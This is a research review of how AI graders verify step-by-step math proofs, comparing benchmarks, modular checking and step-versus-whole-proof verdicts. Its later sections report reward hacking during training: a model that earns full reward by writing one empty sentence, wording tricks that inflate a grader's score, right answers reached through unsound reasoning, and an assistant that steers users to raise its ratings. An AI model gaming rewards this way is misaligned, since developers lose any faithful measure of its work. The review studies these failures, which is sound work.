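In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts labelled only the first error in each solution. If one line calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, the next line may do correct algebra with the wrong number, and it is debatable whether that line is correct. Labelling only the first error avoids this question, while Hard2Verify settles it by a rule. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems ranging from primary-school arithmetic to olympiads. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts still found a wrong step in 3.5% for the easiest problems and 51.8% for the hardest.

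Three experts with doctoral-level training first labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more experts, and discarded the solution if no three gave the same label. They discarded about 30% of the solutions. Among those they kept, the first three experts had all agreed on 47.8% of the flawed solutions and 80.1% of the correct ones in the hardest set, and on 66.7% and 95.9% in the easiest set. Agreement must have been lower before the discards, and the remaining solutions are probably easier to grade than a random sample.

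The experts only had to find a mistake in a finished solution, but when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves, they hesitated, and their work got slower and worse. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions. On those problems, even highly trained people apparently couldn't judge a step confidently from the step and its premises alone.

In under 1% of cases, the experts accepted every step of a solution whose final answer didn't match the answer key, so either they had missed an error or the key was wrong. The researchers discarded these solutions. They had no similar check for solutions that reached the right answer, and they acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, especially on olympiad problems.

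Song, Su and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the labelling for *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o insert mistakes into correct solutions from the data of Lightman and colleagues. The mistakes included missing conditions and contradictions between two steps. The benchmark has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and accepted the change in over 92% of them. If the rest are similar, up to about 500 items may have a faulty change.

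Some of the inserted faults are redundant steps, which are unnecessary but not false. A grader that accepts them may be right about validity and still lose points. That may be one reason people scored only 83.8 on a scale that combines F1 scores for right and wrong steps. The best models in January 2025 scored 68.8. Leniency was common here too. One process reward model, RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, accepted 95% of correct steps and caught only 13% of wrong ones. Another, Skywork-7B, was too strict, accepting only 30% of correct steps and catching 80% of wrong ones.

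A good score on one benchmark may be a poor guide to performance on another. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a process reward model from the Alibaba team that made ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues reported in October 2025 that its balanced F1 for finding the first error was 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify's problems are harder, most ask for a proof instead of a short answer, and stronger models wrote the solutions, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The 37.3 is also rather uncertain. Pandit and colleagues chose the model's cut-off score on 100 of the 200 solutions, and the published percentages are consistent with a test on the other 100, of which only 18 were correct.

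Hard2Verify reports no rate of agreement between annotators, though its labels went through three rounds of review. The annotators had the official solutions, but they could also use language models and may occasionally have repeated a model's mistake. When a proof left out a case, they marked its last step wrong because no existing step contained the error. A grader could reasonably object to an earlier step instead and be scored as wrong.

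With labels like these, small differences between strong graders mean little. If one label in twenty is wrong at random, even a perfect grader scores only about 95%. Hard2Verify has 42 correct whole solutions, so changing a grader's verdict on one of them changes the share of them it accepts by 2.4 percentage points. That is nearly as much as the gap between GPT-5's scores on steps and on whole solutions.

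In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to first-error labels for a different reason. Proofs by models often contain a harmless slip, such as a mistake in notation, before the error that invalidates the argument. A grader that ignored the slip and found the fatal error would be marked wrong. The paper's experts read every proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, which a small correction can fix. Hard2Verify's annotators had to record every error, however minor, so the same proof could count as valid on AdvancedMathBench and flawed on Hard2Verify.

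### Too strict or too lenient

A single score also doesn't show what kind of mistake a grader makes. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (May 2026) distinguishes three kinds. Going by its step verdicts on Hard2Verify, GPT-5 accepted 10 flawed solutions, rejected 6 correct ones, and rejected 41 flawed ones at the wrong step.

One of the missed errors in the study is simple arithmetic. A solution simplified x − 16 + 100 − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59. The small open model Qwen3-8B repeated the wrong result without redoing the sum and accepted it. In a false rejection, the same model agreed with a step's result but faulted the step for using a rounded decimal for √8. The researchers suspected from such cases that the model leans towards a verdict before it writes its analysis, and that the analysis mostly serves to justify that verdict.

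To test this, they recorded the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, at the paragraph break just before it judged a wrong step. They then took the average difference between the hidden states when it caught the error and when it missed it. Adding this difference to the hidden states while the model graded new solutions made it stricter. At the best setting, it missed a third fewer flawed solutions. A similar adjustment in the lenient direction cut false rejections by 56.5%. After the change towards strictness, the model also redid calculations and named the actual error, rather than only changing its verdict.

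Applying the same adjustment to every solution mostly reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other. The study got better results by adding a small model that estimates whether the whole solution is correct, then makes the grader more lenient or stricter accordingly. This method also limited the adjustment to paragraph breaks that seemed to need it. With it, a trained grader called FARE-20B accepted 81.0% of the correct solutions in Hard2Verify, up from 76.2%, and found the first error in 37.3% of the flawed ones, up from 28.5%. A rough estimate of whether the whole solution is correct therefore seems to help a grader judge the steps, which is some evidence against the idea that steps are best judged on their own.

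Voting helped much less with missed errors than with false alarms. A single run of Qwen3-8B accepted 78.6% of Hard2Verify's correct solutions and found the first error in 18.0% of flawed ones. A vote over eight runs accepted 92.1% of correct solutions but found the first error in only 18.8% of flawed ones. The runs may tend to miss the same errors, but the way the vote works could also explain the result. Runs that reject a solution can split over which step is wrong, while all the runs that accept it vote for the same answer.

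Instructions can also make a grader too strict. In April 2026, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* compared several prompts and found that the one asking for step-by-step grading made models reject correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell the most, by 27.3%. This may be because a model that checks one step at a time overlooks how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent inconsistency.

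The grader in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (June 2026) accepts a proof only if it has verified every step, but checks a second time before rejecting one. If that second check were independent and had GPT-5's error rates from Hard2Verify, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5.65% to 0.3%, but the miss rate would rise from 21% to 38%. The actual procedure should miss fewer errors than this, because a step that passes the second check becomes unverified again and the grader still has to confirm it.

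### Newer graders

Later models are still lenient. In July 2026 Kong and colleagues tested several on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The graders judged each proof as a whole and explained their verdict. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared the explanation with the experts' analysis, and its assessments agreed with human experts' 96.7% of the time. The last column counts only rejections whose explanations passed this comparison.

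| Grader (July 2026) | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than six in ten invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected many more of them, but also rejected a fifth of the valid ones. When a rejection counted only if the grader's reasons were correct, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points across all the models tested. Similarly, GPT-5 gave wrong locations for errors on Hard2Verify. Scoring only the verdict therefore overstates how well a grader identifies what is wrong.

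These proofs were harder to judge than usual, because the researchers had removed those on which repeated runs of a smaller grader easily agreed. The choice of proofs can affect measured accuracy as much as the choice of model. In April 2026, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* found balanced accuracies from 76.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. The preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 71.5% on the July proofs at the highest effort.

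Kong and colleagues also trained a grader that reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. Such a rule would normally reject many valid proofs, and the expert-labelled examples made this worse because most of them were flawed proofs. So the researchers used the experts' corrections to repair about 1,200 flawed proofs and included them in training as valid examples. On proofs kept out of training, the grader's balanced F1 was 82.1, well above GPT-5.5's score on the same proofs.

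## Controlled comparisons: a step alone, a step with its premises, the whole proof

The graders on Hard2Verify read the whole solution even when they marked its steps one by one, so their scores don't show whether a step is easier to judge on its own. Testing that requires keeping the proofs the same and changing what the grader sees. The most direct test so far is *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, from a group at Stanford. A language model rewrites each proof so that every part comes with the premises it needs, and a grader then checks the parts one at a time.

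### Writing the premises beside the step

The rewritten proof is in ordinary mathematical English and consists of modules, each with premises, a conclusion and a proof. A module may use the conclusions of other modules, as long as the reasoning is never circular. It may also inherit premises from the larger unit it belongs to. For example, if a section begins by letting S be a vector space, every lemma in it can use S without defining it again. A module can inherit directly from only one unit, because definitions from two units might conflict.

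The grader sees one module's premises, conclusion and proof, along with the statements, but not the proofs, of any other results the module uses. It assumes those results are true and checks whether the proof establishes the conclusion and whether each result's conditions hold where the proof applies it.

This makes several kinds of hidden context visible. In the earlier example about absolute values, the module that proves |x| = x would state the premise x ≥ 0, so a module about negative x could not use that result without violating that premise.

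The paper's example is a model's solution to problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution proves that a set S never contains both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} has members of both signs but no number together with its negative. The rewritten version puts the earlier result next to the proof that overstates it, and the grader rejected the lemma. A grader that saw only the later line could not know what the solution had already proved. A grader with the whole solution could look it up, but would first have to suspect that the two statements differed. The researchers chose this example because the method succeeded on it, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often the method works.

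### A bound on how much each check must read

The paper proves that the checks stay short however long the proof is. Suppose that no module's premises, conclusion or proof is longer than L characters, and that no module inherits premises through more than D levels. Each check then needs a context of at most

c × L(L + D + 1),

where c depends only on the grader. The number of modules does not appear. The argument is a simple count. A module inherits from at most D others, and it can use at most L results, since citing one takes at least one character. Each of these adds text of limited length, and so does the module itself. A proof with ten times as many modules therefore needs ten times as many checks, but no longer ones. A grader that reads the whole proof at once needs a context that grows with the proof.

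The theorem applies to any fixed grader that works in time proportional to the length of its input, including one that accepts everything, so it does not guarantee accurate verdicts. To argue that short checks improve verdicts, the researchers rely on the observation that language models tend to do worse on longer inputs. They also assume that a suitable rewritten proof exists and that somebody can produce it. The theorem's procedure uses the weakest-link rule, so false alarms still add up in long proofs.

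The bound L(L + D + 1) is loose. With L = 1,000 and D = 3, it is just over a million characters, which is longer than most proofs. The measured lengths are more informative. On Hard2Verify, the text in each check did not grow with the length of the solution.

### Four views of the same olympiad solutions

In the experiments, another call to the model, called the calibrator, replaces the weakest-link rule. The calibrator reads the whole original solution, the rewritten version and the errors that the module checks reported, then gives the final verdict on each original step. It can dismiss errors that the rewriting introduced and add errors that the module checks missed.

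The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini for every stage of their method and for the comparison grader, which read each original solution once and marked every step. They ran each method several times on the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify and counted a step as flagged if any run marked it wrong. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the method flagged, and precision is the share of flagged steps that were wrong. The paper plots most of these results as curves and gives few exact values.

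| What the grader sees | Calls per run | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole solution | 1 | About 90% with eight runs | Below the modular method at equal recall |
| One original step and the problem | About 9 | 61% with four runs | 73% with four runs |
| One original step and the whole solution | About 9 | Six runs to match one reading of the whole | Higher than for isolated steps |
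| Each module with its premises, then the whole solution | About 22 | About 90% with eight runs | 28% fewer false flags than the whole-solution grader with eight runs |

The grader did worst on isolated steps. The paper doesn't label its figures of 61% and 73%, but 73% is presumably precision and 61% recall. If so, the grader missed about 300 of the 780 wrong steps and flagged about 180 of the 1,080 correct ones as wrong.

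Showing the grader the rest of the solution improved both measures, which is direct evidence that missing context causes mistakes. But nine calls that each checked one step still found fewer wrong steps than a single call that checked every step. The step-by-step grader needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the single call's recall. Dividing the work therefore doesn't explain the modular method's results.

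When scored on individual steps, the modular method matched the whole-solution grader on recall and raised fewer false flags. When scored on whole solutions, it caught many more of the flawed ones, but its precision was not always higher. Precision means little here because 158 of the 200 solutions are flawed, so a grader that rejected every solution would have a precision of 79%.

The researchers also tested versions of the method with parts removed. In one version, a single call graded the whole rewritten proof, without separate module checks. It did better than the grader that read the original proof, but not as well as the full method. Writing out the premises therefore seems to help even a grader that reads the whole proof at once.

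Another version kept the module checks but allowed the calibrator only to translate rejected modules into rejected steps, without making its own judgments. This version did worse than the plain whole-solution grader, although it used about 22 calls instead of one. That looks like serious evidence against local checking, since this version is the closest to the theorem.

Hard2Verify's labels may explain part of it, because they also count steps as wrong when their only fault is an inherited error. A module check should accept a later module that follows validly from a false lemma. The calibrator is normally told to mark such steps wrong, and without its judgment the method would lose credit for most of them. The same rule also penalizes checking steps in isolation. The researchers scored all these versions step by step, so the results don't distinguish poor checking from a mismatch with the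 labels.

The prompts also differed. The calibrator had instructions to ignore harmless terseness and routine algebra that the solution leaves out. The whole-solution grader used the benchmark's original prompt, which mentions neither. Some of the 28% reduction in false flags may come from those instructions.

### Known errors in research papers

Olympiad solutions are short enough to read at once, so any benefit from modules should be larger on research papers. The Stanford group collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error and said where it was. One author's note says that the proof of Lemma 5 is wrong and that it is no longer known if the main result is true. In another paper, a reader had found a mistake in the calculations for a lemma, but the main results survived. The 100 papers have 109 known errors between them. (An appendix describes a smaller selection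 of 35 papers, so it is not entirely clear how the researchers chose all 100.)

Each method received the uncorrected version of each paper and had to list the errors and their locations. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. But the modular method found more of them at every number of runs, reported fewer errors that weren't among the known ones, and found all the known errors in a larger share of the papers. The advantage held for three sizes of GPT-5.4 on a subset of 35 papers.

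These papers may contain errors that their authors never reported, so some apparent false alarms could be correct, and the precision figures are lower limits. The labels give only an error's location, so a grader that flags the right lemma for the wrong reason still gets credit. The researchers did not test isolated steps on these papers, which have no natural division into steps.

To reduce the problem of wrong reasons, they used a smaller benchmark from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians referee AI proofs of research problems. The benchmark has 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 errors that the referees described. In one run with GPT-5.5, the modular method had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the whole-proof grader.

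This is the best-controlled comparison in the paper. The calibrator could not add errors or overrule a module check's mathematics. It could dismiss an objection only by quoting a passage of the original that supplied what the check had marked as missing. Both graders also had similar instructions about which gaps to ignore. Before grading, both methods checked whether the submission proved the problem as posed, which the weakest-link rule cannot determine.

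But it is also the smallest comparison. The gap in recall is about three errors out of 24. The researchers used a model to judge whether each reported error matched one of the referees', and when they checked eight of the matches it had accepted for the modular method, they disagreed with two. The result favours stated premises, but judging a few matches differently could remove most of the gap.

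### What the modular method costs

Eight runs on Hard2Verify cost $30 with the whole-solution grader and $264 with the modular method. On the 100 research papers, the costs were $76 and $772. One modular run therefore costs about as much as nine or ten whole-solution runs, so comparing the methods at equal numbers of runs gives the modular method a much larger budget.

The researchers answer that the extra money would not have helped the whole-solution grader, because its curve stays below the modular one no matter how many runs they combine. On First Proof, the whole-solution grader's recall barely rose with more runs, while the modular method's rose from 0.66 to 0.71.

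This is a good reply for repeated readings of the same kind, but there are other ways to spend the money. Longer reasoning, for example, helped a small grader on Hard2Verify far more than repeated short attempts did. The experiments with GPT-5.4 mini kept its reasoning effort at medium. They don't show how well one reading of the whole solution would do with ten times as much reasoning, or with a stronger model at the same total price. Those comparisons matter most for the claim that dividing a proof gives better verdicts for the same effort.

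About half the cost on Hard2Verify went into writing the modules and comparing them with the original. The comparison is needed because rewriting a proof can introduce a mistake, which may make a correct proof fail, or repair one, which may let a flawed proof pass the module check. The instructions forbid repairs, and a separate call compares each module with the original and sends unfaithful ones back. After three failed attempts, the method uses the rewrite anyway if a program can read its format.

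Leaving out this comparison cut the cost by about a quarter and made the results only slightly worse, so unfaithful rewriting was apparently not a large problem here. However, the calibrator saw the original and may have corrected some of the errors. An author who wrote in modules from the start would avoid the problem and much of the cost, and the researchers suggest training models to do this.

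### One verdict per proof against one per step

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compares step verdicts with a single verdict on the whole proof, which Hard2Verify did not do. The open model GPT-OSS-120B checked 429 proofs from recent competitions in two ways. In the first, it read a proof and gave a verdict. In the second, it divided the proof into steps, judged each highlighted step in a separate call, and accepted the proof only if every step passed. Both methods used a majority vote of five.

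| Method | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that were correct | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole proof | 78.5% | 7.9% | 73.6% | 89.1% |
| One verdict per step | 36.4% | 1.2% | 89.4% | 85.1% |

(The share of flawed proofs accepted follows from the published figures, which imply that about 94 of the 429 proofs were correct.)

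Effort was again unequal, but this time the step method used more. It made an extra call for every step and still gave fewer correct verdicts. Mahdavi and colleagues think that requiring every step to pass probably caused the many false rejections, which fits the earlier arithmetic. If the vote was over complete passes through the proof, voting on each step before combining the verdicts might have prevented many of those rejections.

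The step method is a better filter than its overall accuracy suggests. Passing it multiplies a proof's odds of being correct by about 30, compared with about 10 for the single verdict. A developer with thousands of candidate proofs might prefer the step method even though it rejects two thirds of the correct ones.

However, the same model was just as strict without separate calls when it read whole proofs with a prompt that required a rigorous justification of every step. It accepted only 26.2% of the correct proofs, and 95.0% of the proofs it accepted were correct. So the step method's advantage as a filter may come mainly from its strictness.

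Judging one step with the whole solution in view missed too many errors in the Stanford test but rejected too many correct proofs in the test by Mahdavi and colleagues. Differences in scoring probably explain much of this. The Stanford group scored individual steps, including those that were wrong only because they relied on an earlier error. Mahdavi and colleagues scored whole proofs, so one false alarm was enough to reject a correct proof. The models and prompts also differed.

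A single reading of the whole proof can also miss errors. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to check 48 flawed proofs that GPT-OSS, a weaker model, had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5 accepted seven of the proofs. Taking the majority of five judgments didn't fix this, and neither did showing GPT-5 a correct solution.

One of the accepted proofs has to show that the number of certain lists, each with n rows, is divisible by n + 1. It places the rows around a polygon with n + 1 corners and marks the corner left over. Rotating the polygon puts the arrangements into groups of n + 1, so their number is divisible by n + 1. The proof then claims that arrangements and lists match one to one, which GPT-5 called clear. But the marked corner can be in any of n + 1 positions, so each list gives n + 1 arrangements, and the argument doesn't establish anything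 about the number of lists. The same reasoning would show that n + 1 always divides 2ⁿ, the number of lists of n zeros and ones, which is false for n = 2 because 3 does not divide 4.

A few consecutive lines contain everything needed to find this error. Checking the matching claim separately might catch this kind of mistake, but Mahdavi and colleagues did not try their step method on these 48 proofs.

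Whole-proof graders can also score well by using clues unrelated to validity. On another set of graded proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that rejected a proof if the problem mentioned a triangle, and otherwise accepted it only if it contained three hyphens in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models had done badly at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than others, used the hyphens to separate sections. Rewriting proofs into modules would remove the hyphens, but not every sign of which model wrote the proofs.

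### Condensed reasoning and a mechanical checker

The Stanford method adds context to each part of a proof, while *OPV* shortens what the grader has to read. A model condenses a long chain of reasoning into the steps that lead to the answer, leaving out abandoned attempts and repeated calculations. A trained grader then looks for the first wrong step in this summary.

On the project's own benchmark, the trained grader's F1 score for telling correct solutions from flawed ones was 83.1, compared with 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview, a much larger model. Every model read the same summaries and took a majority of eight attempts. The result shows the value of training on some 40,000 expert annotations, but it doesn't show that summaries are easier to grade than the original reasoning, because no model in this comparison read the original reasoning.

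The same experiments do vary one piece of context, the correct final answer. On that benchmark, the trained grader either identified the exact wrong step or correctly accepted the solution 78.9% of the time with the answer and 71.9% without it. The answer made almost no difference on the easier solutions in ProcessBench. Information from outside a step can evidently help a grader judge it, at least when the problem is hard.

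Summaries can also omit context. In a separate check of 50 solutions flagged by the grader, experts found that six were correct. The grader had flagged two of those six because their summaries left logical gaps. These summaries were the short solutions that the original model wrote after its reasoning, not new ones made for the grader. A summary could also leave out a real mistake and let a flawed argument pass, but experts can't tell how often that happens by checking only flagged solutions.

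In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced the model grader with a program. They used mostly logic puzzles, such as working out which of three people owns the cat. A language model makes one claim at a time in a fixed format, and the program keeps a table of the remaining possibilities. If Alice has the cat, the program removes the cat from everyone else's list and fills in anything that now has only one possible value. It rejects any claim that contradicts the table.

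The program makes no careless mistakes, but it checks only whether a claim is consistent with the claims it has already accepted, not whether the claim follows from the clues. If the model wrongly assigns the dog to Alice at the start, nothing in the table contradicts it, because the program does not use the clues printed in the puzzle.

On 14 puzzles, the model solved none with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 12 with the checker. With the checker and a hint about which unknown had the fewest possibilities left, it solved all 14. But when Usmanova and colleagues tested the parts separately, the model solved 100% with hints alone and 72% with checking alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model which unknown to work on next.

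Ordinary reasoning used one model call per puzzle, while the new method used one for every claim, so the effort was far from equal. The evaluation covers only 84 problems, and on the 15 from a law-school admission test, answering directly in one call already got every problem right. The experiments measure how many problems the model solves, not how accurately the checker judges steps, so they offer little evidence on whether a step is easier to grade than a whole solution.

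## Selection and training: what happens when models are optimized against step graders

A developer can use a grader to pick the best of many solutions or to reward the model that writes them. Both uses favour wrong solutions that the grader accepts, so the grader's accuracy on ordinary solutions can be a poor predictor of how well selection or training will work.

Suppose a grader accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. On a problem that a model solves half the time, about 99% of the accepted solutions are right. On a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts, the grader accepts about ten wrong solutions for every correct one, so about 9% of the accepted solutions are right.

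Training repeats this selection many times. Suppose that for every ten correct solutions, a model writes one wrong solution that the grader always accepts, and that the grader rejects 10% of correct solutions. If each round of training keeps solutions in proportion to how often they pass, the two kinds are equally common after about 22 rounds. After 44, the wrong ones outnumber the correct ones by ten to one. Real training is less regular, but even a small bias in the grader can have a large effect if training continues long enough.

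### Early results under light pressure

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. One version saw five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The other trained to imitate complete human solutions. Using the most common answer from 96 attempts, the first version had a final-answer error rate of 23.5% and the second 22.3%. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% from the first version and 11.4% from the second had a wrong step.

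The fall in reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4% mentioned earlier is harder to interpret. The 14.0% came from a different, larger model that had only seen examples in its prompt, while the 3.4% came from a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained against an outcome grader, a reward model that had learned only from final answers. The figure was 3.8% with a grader that had also learned from human step labels. The researchers checked about 200 solutions per model, so the two results differ by less than one solution. The human raters also disagreed a lot. The 3.4% falls to 0% if both raters had to see an error, and rises to 6.8% if one was enough.

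This experiment suggests that a learned grader can be a better reward than the answer key it learned from, though it doesn't show that step labels produce a better grader than outcome labels. When training started from the model with five examples, 12.4% of right answers contained reasoning errors after training against the key, compared with 5.5% after training against the outcome grader. The final-answer error rate was also lower with the grader, at 13.8% instead of 16.6%. Uesato and colleagues think this happened because the outcome grader had learned to recognise correct steps.

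The training put only light pressure on the graders. It lasted at most five rounds, and the researchers kept the model from the round with the fewest wrong final answers. A longer run, without an answer key to decide when to stop, might have exposed more of the graders' mistakes.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues tested selection alone. A version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems. The step grader estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. The highest-scoring solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome grader did slightly better than a majority vote on the answer, and the step grader's lead over both grew with the number of solutions per problem.

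The step grader also did best on 234 problems from recent exams, choosing from 100 solutions to each. It chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome grader and 61.3% for the majority vote. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the outcome grader did worse than the majority vote. In calculus, the outcome grader scored 68.9%, the vote 80.0% and the step grader 86.7%.

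One problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the model solved in about 0.1% of attempts. Only about two of the 1,860 solutions were correct, yet the step grader ranked a correct one first. The researchers selected this example because it was a success, but it shows that a grader can sometimes find a correct solution even at the very low success rates in the calculation above.

On the easiest problems, the outcome grader's choices became slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger sample was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored highly. The step grader's choices did not get worse on the same solutions, though it also accepted some mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that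 the bags end up with the same contents. The step grader accepted a step that counted five favourable cases out of 30, one for each colour, which led to an answer of 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, and returning either one works, so there are ten favourable cases and the answer is 1/3.

The two large graders had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by training two small graders on the same solutions, labelled by the large step grader. One small grader was trained on labels that marked the first wrong step. The other was trained on a single label per solution, which was positive if the large grader had accepted every step. The small grader trained on step labels chose better solutions at every amount of training data tested.

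This is good evidence that step labels help train a grader, but not that steps are easier to judge. Both sets of labels came from the same verdicts, so they were equally accurate about whether a solution contained a mistake. The step labels also showed where the mistake was, which the other small grader had to infer.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, also trained outcome and step graders on the same solutions, then tested them on the 500 problems from Lightman's experiment. With Qwen2.5-3B, increasing the number of candidate solutions from 8 to 128 lowered the outcome grader's accuracy from 51.6% to 49.2%, while the step grader's rose from 54.2% to 54.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B, both fell, from 47.4% to 45.6% for the outcome grader and from 48.0% to 47.6% for the step grader.

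The step grader's advantage was less consistent when the graders chose which partial solutions a model should continue. With 100 candidates, the two kinds of grader were within one percentage point of each other for two of the three models tested, and the step grader led by about three points for the third. Learned step graders seem somewhat less likely than learned outcome graders to favor wrong solutions when selecting among many candidates, but their lead is much smaller here than in Lightman's exam results.

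### Two runs in which the step grader was the only reward

Selection can only find mistakes that a model already makes, whereas training can make rare mistakes common. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Under Attack* when they rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model with step graders alone. They trained it on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the ones with above-average scores more likely.

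One run used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the grader. After each step, the grader estimates how likely the solution is to succeed, and the reward was its estimate after the last step. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%.

Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the increase came from wording by having a language model rephrase the trained model's solutions to problems from 2025 without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. Wrong mathematics that looks more sophisticated could also keep its score after rephrasing, so the other 57% is not necessarily better reasoning.

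A test on ordinary solutions showed little sign of this. When the researchers rephrased solutions by models that had not been trained against the grader, scores fell by only 0.02 on average. That test used a larger Skywork grader, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result is consistent with the objection that a measurement made before training may not hold afterwards.

The grader in the other run was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

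This grader looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step. The sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no error. A serious attempt at a hard problem might have ten steps, and a low score on any of them lowers the reward, so the safest policy is to write something that makes no mathematical claim and stop.

A more accurate step grader wouldn't solve this, because it would be right to accept the sentence. The reward, like the weakest-link rule, scores the steps a model writes but doesn't measure whether they make progress.

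Lightman and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem. Their labellers could mark a step as neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and early in the project some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. In the final scoring, the researchers counted these steps as correct. That was harmless when the grader only chose among finished solutions, and counting them as wrong gave 77.4% accuracy instead of 78.2%. But in Tiwari's experiment, the model could get full reward by writing only neutral steps.

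A developer could exclude the empty sentence by requiring a final answer, or by checking separately that the solution does what the problem asks. Neither would stop the long, wrong solutions that the Skywork grader rewarded. That grader is already meant to measure progress, but its estimates were wrong.

These are only two runs with a small model, and nearly all its solutions were wrong from the start, so the reward had few good ones to reinforce. The graders were open models from around 2025, and stronger ones may be harder to exploit. However, Zhang and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model that was much better at mathematics against an ordinary step grader. The reward rose quickly, the solutions became long and repetitive, and accuracy on the test problems fell sharply.

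### What an answer key rewards

Training against an answer key would not reward the empty sentence, but it does reward every route to the right number. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) found that models trained this way can reach right answers through unsound reasoning, and calls the places where the right result appears without a valid derivation "Miracle Steps."

The results from Uesato and colleagues are consistent with this, though they are weaker evidence. They further trained the model that had imitated human solutions, this time on final answers alone. Its final-answer error rate fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, but the share of right answers with faulty reasoning rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, an increase too small to be statistically significant. At most, the result shows that the model got more answers right without its reasoning becoming more reliable.

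Outside mathematics, bad behaviour is more likely to improve the measured outcome. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that raises its satisfaction ratings by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

Training against an answer key can leave a model with right answers and bad reasoning, while the runs with step graders produced high grader scores and almost no right answers. Training against a key is clearly safer for someone who needs only a number and has a key for similar problems, but it is much less useful to someone who needs a proof or an explanation for a student.

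### Using the step grader when every answer is wrong

Answer keys also have a practical weakness in GRPO. If a model writes eight solutions and all are wrong, they all get the same reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that is right 5% of the time gets all eight wrong about 66% of the time.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that this happened on 45.6% of their mathematics problems for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and on 39.9% after one pass through the training data. Their method, VeriGate, uses the answer key when the eight answers include both right and wrong ones. It uses a step grader only if all eight are wrong.

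The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. Every run with a step grader used the Qwen grader that had rewarded the empty sentence.

| Reward during training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Step grader only, with the step scores multiplied together | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| The same multiplied scores, used only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% | Not reported |
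| VeriGate's step rewards without the answer key | 21.7% | Not reported |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Both models did better when the answer key was the only reward than when the step grader was. The gap was large for the smaller model and slight for the larger one, but this doesn't establish that larger models are less affected by the grader's mistakes, because their training also differed in other ways. The larger model could write solutions up to four times as long, and its training changed only a small set of added weights.

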